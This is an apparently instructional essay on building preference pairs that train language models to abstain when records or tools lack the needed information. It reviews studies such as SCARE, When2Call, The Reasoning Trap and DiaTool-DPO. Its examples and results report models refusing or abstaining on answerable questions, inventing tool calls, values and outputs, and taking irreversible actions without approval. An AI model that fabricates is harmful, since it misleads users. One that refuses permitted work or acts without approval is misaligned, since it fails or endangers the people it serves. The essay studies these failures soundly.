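A missing field is hardest to notice when the database could easily have had it. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) uses three hospital databases to test systems that check SQL database queries before they run. A quarter of its 4,200 items are unanswerable. For the hardest of these, GPT-4o wrote questions about columns that would be plausible in a hospital database but don't exist. Three annotators had to agree on every question before it entered the dataset.

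One question is about a patient's address, which the database doesn't have. The query offered as an answer takes the column `admission_location` and relabels it "address". Another question is about whether a patient had family visits in intensive care, and the query returns the times of chart entries as visiting times. Both queries return real values from the database, so the answers would look well supported.

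Values from a similar column make good rejected answers for preference pairs. If a user asks when a museum was last renovated and the table has only opening years, the rejected answer should be the museum's opening year, say 1931, not a random year. The model then has to learn not to substitute a similar column for the missing one.

The table shows how well Gemini 2.5 Flash did with two methods. In the first, the model judges the question and checks the query in one pass. In the second, a separate step first decides whether the question is answerable.

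| Outcome | One pass | Separate step first |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized small talk | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Recognized requests beyond SQL, such as predictions | 74.1% | 99.2% |
| Recognized missing columns, questions adapted from an older dataset | 60.3% | 94.7% |
| Recognized missing columns, new and harder questions | 53.6% | 79.1% |
| Rejected an answerable question that had a correct query | 0.5% | 18.7% |

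The separate step caught more unanswerable questions but rejected nearly a fifth of the good ones. A model that is better at judging the question can reduce both kinds of error. When Lee and colleagues gave the reasoning from the separate step to the one-pass method, it recognized 86.6% of all unanswerable questions and rejected only 2.4% of the good ones.

Models also confused missing columns with unclear questions. One question was about a patient's diagnosis "in other departments", but the database had no department columns. A model might call this ambiguous and ask which departments the user means, although no reply could help. A request for clarification can therefore be a rejected answer too.

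### Pairs for what the model knows and what the text holds

A model may know a museum's opening year even if the record lacks it. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) builds different preference pairs depending on whether the model knows the answer and whether the supplied text contains it. The paper used questions with three retrieved Wikipedia passages, but the scheme would also work with records.

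To find out what the model knows, they asked it each question several times without the passages and counted the answer as known if the share of correct responses exceeded a threshold. GPT-4o then judged whether the passages contained or directly implied the answer. In a check of 100 cases, it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, compared with 76% for searching the passages for the answer's words.

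| Model knows it? | Text holds it? | Chosen answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | Wrong answer given with the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer given without them; "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer given without them; the correct answer |

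In the last group, Sun and colleagues marked even the correct answer as rejected, because the model could reach it only by guessing and they didn't want to reward that.

In the second group, the chosen answer is correct but the input doesn't support it. A builder who wants faithful answers should move that answer to the rejected side and make an abstention the chosen answer.

Sun and colleagues tried a similar rule, training the model to answer only if the passages contained the answer. Accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 64.1% for the full scheme. But their measure counts correct answers from memory as successes, so a model that followed the stricter rule perfectly would lose points for withholding them. The lower score is therefore not a reason to avoid that rule when faithfulness is the goal.

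The table shows the full scheme's effect on a Llama 2 7B model already trained to handle irrelevant passages. A question is "answerable" if the answer was in the model's own knowledge or in the passages.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and correct abstentions, as a share of all questions | 46.2% | 64.1% |
| Correct answers, as a share of answerable questions | 70.2% | 63.7% |
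| Abstentions, as a share of unanswerable questions | 0% | 65.0% |

The model learned to abstain, but 38.3% of its abstentions were on answerable questions. It also made less use of good passages. When only the passages contained the answer, it answered correctly 52.8% of the time, down from 61.7%.

The training combined DPO, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and a small extra task of predicting the question's group. Removing different parts had very different effects.

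| Training | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Without DPO | 38.8% | 78.6% |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Without the group that neither source can answer | 73.3% | 0% |

The model abstained far too often without DPO. DPO is the only part of this training in which "I don't know" is sometimes the rejected answer, so those pairs probably limit over-refusal. Without supervised fine-tuning, the model hardly abstained, probably because DPO alone doesn't ensure that the chosen answer becomes more likely.

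### Unwarranted refusal as a rejected answer

If every chosen answer in a dataset is an abstention, a model can satisfy all the pairs by always abstaining. Adding pairs built from intact records, with the abstention as the rejected answer, prevents this, just as pairing the 1931 and 1913 records stops a model from always preferring one year.

An earlier method, Trust-Align, based such refusals on a model's own mistakes. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) wanted models to answer only from the documents supplied and to cite them. They made questions unanswerable by supplying documents that resembled the useful ones but didn't contain the answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, ran it on about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents, and found 40,985 flawed responses. They sorted the flaws into five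 types, all of which they called hallucinations, and a response could have more than one type.

| Type | Responses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answer, which misses facts from the correct one | 14,783 | 0.40 |
| Answering when the documents don't hold the answer | 13,067 | 0.50 |
| Redundant citations | 12,656 | 0.34 |
| Citations that don't support the statement | 9,592 | 0.26 |
| Refusing when the documents do hold the answer | 8,786 | 0.50 |

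Each response received a severity score,

$$s = \sum_i w_i e_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of flaw $i$ and $e_i$ measures how badly the response has it. For the two errors about whether to answer, $e_i$ is either 0 or 1. For the others, it is 1 minus a quality score. Suppose a response to an answerable question scores 0.4 for accuracy, 0.5 for avoiding redundant citations and 0.75 for supporting its statements. Its severity is $0.40 \times 0.6 + 0.34 \times 0.5 + 0.26 \times 0.25 = 0.475$, slightly below the 0.50 that an unwarranted refusal adds by itself.

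The weights for inaccurate answers and the two citation errors equal each type's share of the flaws across all three types, so they reflect how common an error is rather than how much harm it does. Someone building medical preference pairs would probably want to set the weights by hand.

Song and colleagues kept the half of the responses with the more severe hallucinations as rejected answers, which left about 19,000 samples. For answerable questions, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer from the known facts and their citations. For unanswerable ones, the chosen answer was a refusal.

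The table compares Llama 3 8B trained with Trust-Align to the same model trained with FRONT, a method that trains models to cite documents. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well each model chose between answering and refusing.

| Test | Refusal score, FRONT | Refusal score, Trust-Align | Answerable questions | Questions answered after Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 41.6 | 65.5 | 64.3% | 56.4% |
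| QAMPARI | 22.8 | 70.7 | 29.5% | 22.4% |
| ELI5 | 17.9 | 63.6 | 20.7% | 15.5% |

FRONT's model answered almost everything. On each of the three tests, the Trust-Align model answered fewer questions than were answerable, so it must have refused some that it should have answered. When Song and colleagues left all unanswerable questions out of the training data, the model answered every question in ASQA.

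Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone gave refusal scores of 66.1, 71.1 and 65.1 on the three tests, slightly higher than with DPO, so DPO doesn't explain the better refusals. DPO mainly improved the citations. At least for this model, the answers and refusals in the training data mattered more than the preference loss. In Divide-Then-Align, however, supervised fine-tuning without DPO led to heavy over-refusal, so builders have reason to compare the two methods on their own data.

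### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model can detect that information is missing and still give an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examined this in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it in two such models. They used a judge model to check whether the intermediate steps mentioned the missing condition, and compared the result with the final answer.

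| Model and treatment | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Answered solvable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% |
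| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% |

The untrained models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they noticed the gap. Detection is clearly not enough.

Judge-Then-Solve makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and abstain if it decides the question isn't. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, the method uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. The model gets one point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, loses one for abstaining on a solvable question, and gets zero for a wrong answer. It gets further rewards only if its judgement matches what it then does.

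Judge-Then-Solve nearly closed the gap between how often the models noticed missing information and how often they abstained, but the share of solvable questions they answered fell by 5 to 8 percentage points. For Qwen, the prompt alone achieved most of the improvement with a much smaller drop. Qwen was no better at noticing missing information with Judge-Then-Solve than with the prompt, and it still missed more than a quarter of cases.

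Stopping early may partly explain the success, because a model that keeps working after it finds a gap has more opportunities to assume a value. DeepSeek's average response to an unanswerable question fell from about 2,600 tokens to 349. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also links more efficient reasoning to better abstention.

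Preference pairs could target this failure. The rejected answer would be "The record has no opening year, but the building's style suggests 1931", and the chosen answer would be just "The record has no opening year". Because both answers say the year is missing, the pair would train the model not to guess after saying so. None of these studies has tested such pairs.

### What a useful abstention contains

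Many models that abstain don't explain why. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tested this with unanswerable questions, such as one that asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 47.2% of them but identified what was missing on only 2.3%. With five worked examples in the prompt, it identified what was missing on 36.7%, while its abstention rate barely changed. The model could evidently explain many of its abstentions but rarely did so without examples.

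Liang and colleagues trained a 3B model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a bare "I don't know" received 0.3 points on an unanswerable question, while an abstention that correctly explained the problem received 1. The share of unanswerable questions where the model abstained and identified the problem rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. That share was 50.2% without the extra reward for explanations, but only 8.5% without supervised fine-tuning. The examples of good explanations in the fine-tuning therefore helped more than the extra reward.

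A builder who works with structured data can write these explanations easily, because the program that deletes a field can record which one it deleted. *PassiveQA* (2026) similarly uses code to select the reason for an abstention before a language model writes it up. It distinguishes between a topic absent from the data and one that is present without the needed information. *RefusalBench* has a separate label for data at the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question is about a city's average income.

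Abstentions should also include whatever the record does support. If a user asks who designed the museum and when it opened, and only the year is missing, the model should name the designer and say that the record doesn't give the opening year.

| Answer | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Ines Varga designed it, but the record has no opening year" | None; this is the chosen answer |
| "I don't know" | Withholds the architect |
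| "The record has no opening year" | Withholds the architect |
| "Ines Varga designed it, but the record has no location" | Names a gap that doesn't matter here |
| "Ines Varga designed it, and it opened in 1931" | Invents the year |

The specific answer also makes a better training example. A model can reply "I don't know" to any question, and it could produce "The record has no opening year" by copying words from the question. But it has to use the record to name Varga and leave out the year, unless it has memorized who the architect is.

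The output format must let the model abstain. *PhantomFill* (2026) describes a test that asks for the same information in three formats: free text, JSON that allows null or "insufficient evidence", and JSON that requires a value in every field. If the museum application uses the third format, the model can't give the chosen answer, so the builder has to change the format before making pairs.

Builders should also decide whether leaving out a field means the same as setting it to null. Two different data extraction tests are named ExtractBench. The February *ExtractBench* (2026) treats an omitted field and a null as separate states, while the July *ExtractBench* (2026) scores them identically. Both count an invented value as a hallucination when the correct value is null. An explicit null is safer for preference pairs, because a missing field could also mean that the model omitted it by mistake.

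### Fewer inventions or fewer refusals

Training a model to abstain more usually means it gives fewer correct answers. Liang and colleagues trained one version of their model with a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions and another without it.

| Outcome | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable questions | 68.1% | 82.4% |
| Abstained on answerable questions | 20.4% | 36.2% |
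| Answered answerable questions correctly | 57.2% | 46.1% |

The better version depends partly on how many unanswerable questions users ask. If these rates held in actual use, removing the penalty would have the following effects per 1,000 questions.

| Unanswerable questions | Wrong or unsupported answers avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 100 |
| 500 | 95 | 56 |

With 100 unanswerable questions, the more cautious model is better only if a bad answer does more harm than losing about 1.8 correct ones. With 500, that threshold falls to about 0.6 correct answers.

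*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lets users adjust this balance after training by adding a sentence to the prompt that sets the reward for abstaining, from 0.2 to 0.8. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a model told that abstaining is worth 0.8 should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. A hospital and a museum guide could then use the same model with different settings.

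## How are pairs built when the input is a list of tools?

A list of tools gives the model functions it may call to get facts or carry out tasks, whereas the input in the pairs so far supplied the facts directly. Each *tool definition* has a name, a description and parameters, and each parameter has a type and is either required or optional. To use a tool, the model writes a *call* containing the tool's name and the *arguments*, which are the values for the parameters. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result for the model to use in its answer.

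A museum application might have this invented definition:

```json
{
  "name": "get_visitor_count",
  "description": "Returns how many people visited a museum on one day.",
  "parameters": {
    "museum":    {"type": "string", "required": true},
    "date":      {"type": "string", "format": "YYYY-MM-DD", "required": true},
    "age_group": {"type": "string", "options": ["adult", "child"], "required": false}
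  }
}
```

If this is the only tool, a builder can use it to make pairs for four common mistakes.

| Mistake | Request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that doesn't exist | "Book me two tickets for Harrow Quay" | "I can look up visitor numbers, but I can't book tickets" | `book_tickets(museum="Harrow Quay", quantity=2)` |
| Required value the user never gave | "How many people visited Harrow Quay?" | "Which day do you mean?" | `get_visitor_count(museum="Harrow Quay", date="2026-05-03")` |
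| Wrong parameter | "How many children visited Harrow Quay on 3 May 2026?" | `get_visitor_count(museum="Harrow Quay", date="2026-05-03", age_group="child")` | The same call with `age_group="adult"` |
| Needless call | "You said 412 people came on 3 May. Is that more than 400?" | "Yes, 12 more" | `get_visitor_count(museum="Harrow Quay", date="2026-05-03")` |

A program can check whether a called tool exists, whether every required argument is present and whether each argument has the right type. The invented date in the second row passes all three checks. To catch it, the builder has to look for the date in the conversation, where it may appear in another form, such as "last Sunday". A model can also skip the call and invent the result, in which case "412 people visited" is unsupported and there is no call for a program to check.

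The builder can also edit the tool list. Adding a `book_tickets` tool, for example, makes the rejected call in the first row the chosen answer. Including both versions in the dataset encourages the model to use the list.

### Four possible responses to one request

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) turned existing examples of correct tool calls into pairs. For each example, a language model wrote a new request on the same topic that the tool couldn't answer. If the tool had at least two required parameters, the model also wrote a request that left out the value of one of them, which a program had picked from the tool's definition. With fewer required parameters, the request could have ended up with no content.

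Each request came with four responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a question to the user and a statement that the model can't help. All the requests needed a tool, so the direct answer was always invented. The researchers used the right response as the chosen answer and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They then added an equal number of pairs in which the chosen answer made the correct calls and the rejected one had missing or wrong arguments or left out some of the calls.

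They then trained two models with a preference method related to DPO. The last two columns come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls.

| Model and training | Preferred a call when it had no tools | Correct calls when a tool fits | Made no call when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool data | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, fine-tuning on the right responses | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
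| 4B, preference pairs | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary tool data | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, fine-tuning on the right responses | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, preference pairs | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

The preference pairs beat fine-tuning on every measure. The larger model lost none of its accuracy at making tool calls, and the smaller one lost about four points. For the first column, the model only had to give one of the four prepared responses the highest probability, so that column doesn't measure free writing.

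### NVIDIA's penalty for undeclared tools

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025) describes a similar experiment with on-policy answers. The model has 31.6 billion parameters and uses about a tenth of them for each token. It wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 problems, half of them mathematics problems and half multiple-choice questions in science and technology. The researchers turned the 64,000 solutions into about 50,000 preference samples in three categories.

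| Category | Does the prompt declare tools? | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | No | Whether the final answer is right |
| With tools | Yes | Whether the final answer is right |
| Hallucination penalty | No | Any solution with a tool call is rejected |

Training lasted only 50 steps, with a batch size of 128. If each batch held 128 pairs, the model trained on 6,400 in total, which fits the finding that 10,000 samples or fewer worked about as well as 50,000. The loss combined DPO with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

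The researchers tested the model without tools on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted any tool call as a hallucination.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after | Tool hallucination before | Tool hallucination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 80.88% | 84.58% | 1.25% | 0% |
| GPQA | 65.15% | 69.19% | 8.33% | 0.7% |

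Accuracy on AIME25 rose by 3.7 points, but only 1.25% of responses had contained a stray call, so removing those calls can't explain the whole gain. Much of it probably came from the two categories, out of three, that rewarded right answers directly. The GPQA gain may amount to eight questions, since the accuracies match 129 and 137 right answers out of 198, the size of that benchmark's most widely used subset.

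The drop in hallucination on GPQA is more convincing, but the model had no tools in either test, so the results don't show whether DPO made it less likely to use tools when it had them. NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had already done about as well.

### Reasoning training and the cost of correcting it

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, did measure that cost. They first built a test from 296 tools, with two conditions. In the no-tool condition, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has none. In the distractor condition, the request needs one tool and the model has only an unrelated one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A judge model counts a response as a hallucination if the tested model uses or claims to have a missing tool, or answers as though it had the tool's result. When a user asked Qwen2.5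 7B to look up a restaurant with `get_restaurant_address`, it claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The researchers then trained this model with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that require several tools. One version called tools directly, and the other had to write out its reasoning first. They tried two remedies on the reasoning version, DPO and a prompt that forbade tools not explicitly provided.

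| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version with the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step, since the two training runs were otherwise the same. But the reasoning version's score shows that it also learned much more from its training, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of learning more. Training on school mathematics problems that involve no tools also raised tool hallucination, which is stronger evidence. The effect was smaller in much larger models. The reasoning version of Kimi K2, which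 has about a trillion parameters, hallucinated in 4.4% of no-tool cases, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version, and in 21.3% of distractor cases, compared with 15.5%.

The DPO data had two kinds of pair. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen answer said so and the rejected one invented the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen answer called it and the rejected one refused. The second kind was meant to keep the model from becoming passive, but DPO still removed nearly half of the tool-score gain from reinforcement learning, and the model still hallucinated more than the original.

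Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". One DPO run on one small model can't establish that, and the 8B model in *When2Call* is a counterexample, at least for simple calls. But that model had a hallucination rate of 19% before training, and a model that invents tools in 90% of cases may need larger changes to its behaviour. Anyone who trains on such pairs should test the model with and without the tools it needs.

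### Conversations that need a question

If a required value is missing, the model must ask for it before making the call. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) built pairs of whole conversations for this in *DiaTool-DPO*. They started with conversations in which the user gives every value at once. A language model then removed some values from the user's first message and added the questions and replies needed to recover them. To create requests the model should decline, the researchers deleted the right tool from the list.

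| First message | Chosen conversation | Rejected conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every required value | Calls the tool | Asks needless questions; refuses |
| Lacks one or more values | Asks for them, then calls | Calls with invented values; asks for only some of them; refuses |
| Needs a tool that isn't in the list | Declines | Calls a tool anyway, sometimes after asking questions |

Before this training, the model made the mistakes in the second row. When a user wanted to convert dollars to euros without giving an amount, it called the tool with 1,000. When another user asked for help with the tip on a $50 bill, it replied that "the tip percentage you want to give is 10%". The invented 1,000 is more dangerous because users often see only an answer based on the call.

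The two conversations in a pair usually differ in length. When a value was missing, the chosen conversation averaged 4.1 turns and the rejected one 2.8. For requests to decline, the averages were 1.0 and 2.3. A sum of log-ratios has more terms in a longer conversation, so the gap that DPO measures partly reflects length. Jung and colleagues replaced the sums with weighted averages:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\Delta(a_t) - \sum_t w'_t\,\Delta(a'_t)\Big] - \rho\Big)$$

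Here $a_t$ is the model's turn $t$ in the chosen conversation, and $a'_t$ is its turn $t$ in the rejected one. The weights in each conversation add up to 1, and earlier turns count for more. With the paper's settings, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40 for two turns, and 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24 for three. The margin $\rho$ widens the gap needed to reach a given loss. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 2$, the loss falls below $\ln 2$ only when the gap between the two averages exceeds 4.

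The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on a Korean test.

| Training | Correct calls | Asked for missing values | Declined when the tool was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.843 | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| More fine-tuning, on the chosen conversations | 0.457 | 0.806 | 0.913 |
| DPO without the weights or margin | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Full method | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.913 |

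Fine-tuning on the chosen conversations taught the model to ask questions and decline requests, but it nearly halved the score for correct tool calls. DPO avoided this drop, probably because in some pairs the rejected response is a needless question or refusal.

The differences between versions of DPO are less certain. The scores are consistent with a test set of only 36 requests with missing values and 23 that the model should decline. If those counts are right, the full method asked correctly in four more cases than plain DPO and declined correctly in one more. Each figure also comes from a single run. On a different 8B model, the full method raised the score for asking from 0.694 to 0.833 but lowered the score for declining from 0.913 to 0.826.

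A simpler design would end both conversations at the first turn where the model's responses differ. The two answers would then share the same input, as the derivation of DPO requires, and there would be no extra turns to correct for.

### Nineteen kinds of mistake

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) used this simpler design in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. Each pair has one conversation and two possible next turns, with a label for the mistake in the worse one. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, email, calendars and tasks, and defined 19 classes of mistake.

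| Group | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Incorrect call | Wrong tool; nonexistent tool; missing required argument; wrong value; wrong type |
| Format | Referring to another call's result when the prompt doesn't allow it |
| Too many calls | Calling when no tool is needed |
| Too few calls | Answering without looking anything up; claiming a change without making it; guessing a missing value; refusing although a tool fits |
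| Unsafe action | Acting irreversibly without approval; repeating an action such as sending an email; changing an item without reading it first |
| Waste | Looking up a known value; repeating a lookup; making a lookup whose result goes unused; handling items one by one; spreading calls over too many turns |

Simple rules produced most of the rejected turns. To build pairs about waste, a program removed or merged calls in a successful but inefficient conversation and replayed the rest. It kept the change only if the replay ended in the same state without new errors, so the label didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The last kind of waste produced no pairs of its own, which left 18 classes for training.

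The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on 7,580 pairs, alongside ordinary examples of correct behaviour. A control model received the same amount of training on correct examples and no rejected turns. They also tried *unlikelihood training*, which directly lowers the probability of the rejected turn.

| Training | Success on harder office tasks | Success with unfamiliar shop tools | Irreversible shop actions without approval | Made no call when no tool fits (BFCL) |
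|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 | 77.5% |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 | 69.2% |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 | 66.2% |
| Unlikelihood, without the refusal class | 78.7% | 66.0% | 23 | 74.2% |
| Unlikelihood, refusal class only | 78.7% | 87.8% | 16 | 36.2% |

DPO cut the number of unapproved payments, cancellations and refunds from 24 to 5 in 547 shop tasks, but the model completed far fewer of them. Training on some classes seems to have taught the model to avoid legitimate actions that resembled the mistakes. Unlikelihood training with all the classes penalized handling items one at a time, and afterward success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

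In the refusal class, the chosen turn is a tool call and the rejected one is a statement such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". Training on this class alone made the model call tools on almost any request. The other classes weren't tested individually, so these results can't show which are worth keeping.

Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026), in *TOUMAII*, saw a milder form of this effect. They paired correct calls with the failed attempts of small models, many of which hadn't made a call at all. Their 4.5 million pairs include no requests that the model should decline. After DPO on samples of these pairs, a 3B model correctly made no call on 66 to 69% of requests that no tool fitted, down from 76%. (DPO can also fail when two calls are nearly identical, which is a separate problem.)

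Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that models learn from the correct examples, while the rejected ones mainly change how readily the models call tools. *When2Call* found a clear benefit from preference pairs, but its pairs included requests that fell just outside a tool's purpose. None of Kovalenko and Redchych's 19 classes paired a justified refusal with a call to a tool that nearly fit the request.

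The two researchers then added cases of this kind as ordinary training examples. They first removed the necessary tool from some office tasks, which left the rate at which the model correctly made no call on BFCL at 75.0%. Adding 1,500 requests with related but unsuitable tools raised the rate to 89.6%, about the same as before any training, but also increased unapproved irreversible actions in the shop from 24 to 64.

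For the museum application, a request for the number of annual members is therefore a better test of `get_visitor_count` than a request for tickets. The tool sounds relevant but counts visits, so the model would say in the chosen answer that membership figures aren't available and would call the tool in the rejected one. If the application can also cancel bookings or issue refunds, the dataset needs separate pairs in which the model asks for approval before it acts.

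## How similar should the wrong answer be to the right one?

A request for membership figures tests whether a model misuses a visitor-count tool better than a request for tickets does, because the model is more likely to make the wrong call. Wrong facts are also more useful when they are plausible. If a museum's record gives 1931 as the opening year, a model has to read the record to reject "1913", but it can reject "9417" without reading it. However, when the right and wrong answers are almost the same, DPO tends to make both less likely.

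### Pairs that are too easy

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, built preference pairs from Ukrainian court decisions without annotators. A program wrote one pair for each of 2,244 decisions from 2024 that cite at least three provisions. Both answers follow the same template. The chosen answer has the decision's real citations, and the rejected answer has a citation that the program corrupted in one of four ways, picked at random.

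| Name in the dataset | What the program does | Clue that gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Article swap | Cites another article of the same code, such as Article 130 of the Civil Code for Article 625 | None that Ovcharov mentions |
| Law swap | Keeps the article number but names another code | The code doesn't suit the surrounding text |
| Hallucination | Uses an article number from 9000 to 9999 | No Ukrainian code has articles in that range |
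| Anachronism | Cites a random article of another code | Same as for a law swap |

An earlier version of the paper described the last of these as citing a law passed after the decision. But the program doesn't use dates, so the dataset has only three distinct kinds of error.

Ovcharov trained Qwen2.5 3B with DPO on 1,795 of the pairs. On 224 validation pairs, the model ranked the real citations above the corrupted ones 99.7% of the time, averaged over three runs. Its accuracy was near chance after 10 training steps and above 95% after 30, by which time it had seen about 480 pairs. At the end of training, the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss averaged 25.9. A pair with that value has a weight of about $6 \times 10^{-12}$ in the gradient, so training on it further barely changes the model.

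Ovcharov doesn't conclude that the model learned any law. About a quarter of the rejected answers contain an impossible article number, which a model can spot by counting digits. In another half of them, the code doesn't match the boilerplate around it. A model could use only these two clues, guess on the remaining quarter, and score 87.5%.

The real score was higher, so the model must have found a usable signal in the article swaps too. It may have learned which articles courts cite often. Real citations tend to be to common articles, while an article picked at random from a long code is usually obscure. If so, the model could prefer the more commonly cited article without using the facts of the case.

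Ovcharov proposes two harder corruptions, a neighbouring article from the same chapter and a provision that was no longer in force on the date of the decision. Both look normal on the page. For a hallucination pair, the prompt would also have to contain the text of the articles or their dates in force, since otherwise the model could only answer from memory. He also calls for tests in which the model writes its own text, because ranking two finished answers is a different task. (Whether the citation graph is complete enough to verify a citation is a separate problem.)

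A model can recognize a wrong answer by its style even when the content is difficult to judge. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in search models, which learn to rank a relevant document above irrelevant ones. On the Natural Questions test, a model trained with real irrelevant documents scored 77.15 out of 100. A model trained with irrelevant documents written by a language model scored 0.02, and one trained with a mixture of both scored 74.33. The model that scored 0.02 had learned to recognize machine-written text instead of judging relevance.

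The remedy has a language model list what makes the right document relevant and then break just one of those requirements. It also adds a term to the loss that discourages the search model from using a document's source as a clue. The score rose to 78.17. Preference pairs use a different loss, so the damage may be smaller, but the advice is easy to apply to them. A rejected answer about the museum should get one fact wrong and otherwise read as if the same author had written it.

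### Why both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the two answers, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training lowers the log-ratio of the chosen answer to −4 and that of the rejected answer to −20. The number inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (-4 + 20) = 1.6$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.184, even though the chosen answer is now about 55 times less likely than before training. This model is worse than the one in the first DPO example, where the chosen answer became more likely, but that model had a higher loss of 0.474.

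The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. In the museum example, "1931" and "1913" could both become less likely while "1932" becomes more likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO and finds that the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers also both fall on held-out test data.

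The probability that the preferred answer loses can even go to an answer with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

They explain this with the vectors of numbers that a model uses to represent words. A training step makes a word more likely if its vector aligns with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so their shared negative meaning largely cancels out in the subtraction. The remainder can point towards an unrelated word or an opposite one.

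Longer answers can behave the same way. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B refuse unsafe requests more often by training it with DPO on pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal.

The same problem could affect abstention pairs. If the chosen answer is "The record has no opening year" and the rejected one is "I don't know", both are abstentions, and training might move probability to an invented year such as "1931". The experiment with refusals doesn't prove that this would happen with museum records. But a builder who wants more specific abstentions should include plenty of pairs that reject an invented year, and check after training that the model still abstains.

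Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike in the model's internal representation. This raised refusal rates more than keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised term for the chosen answer. Such filtering doesn't help much when the whole dataset consists of one-value edits, because those answers are similar by design.

### Tool calls that differ by one argument

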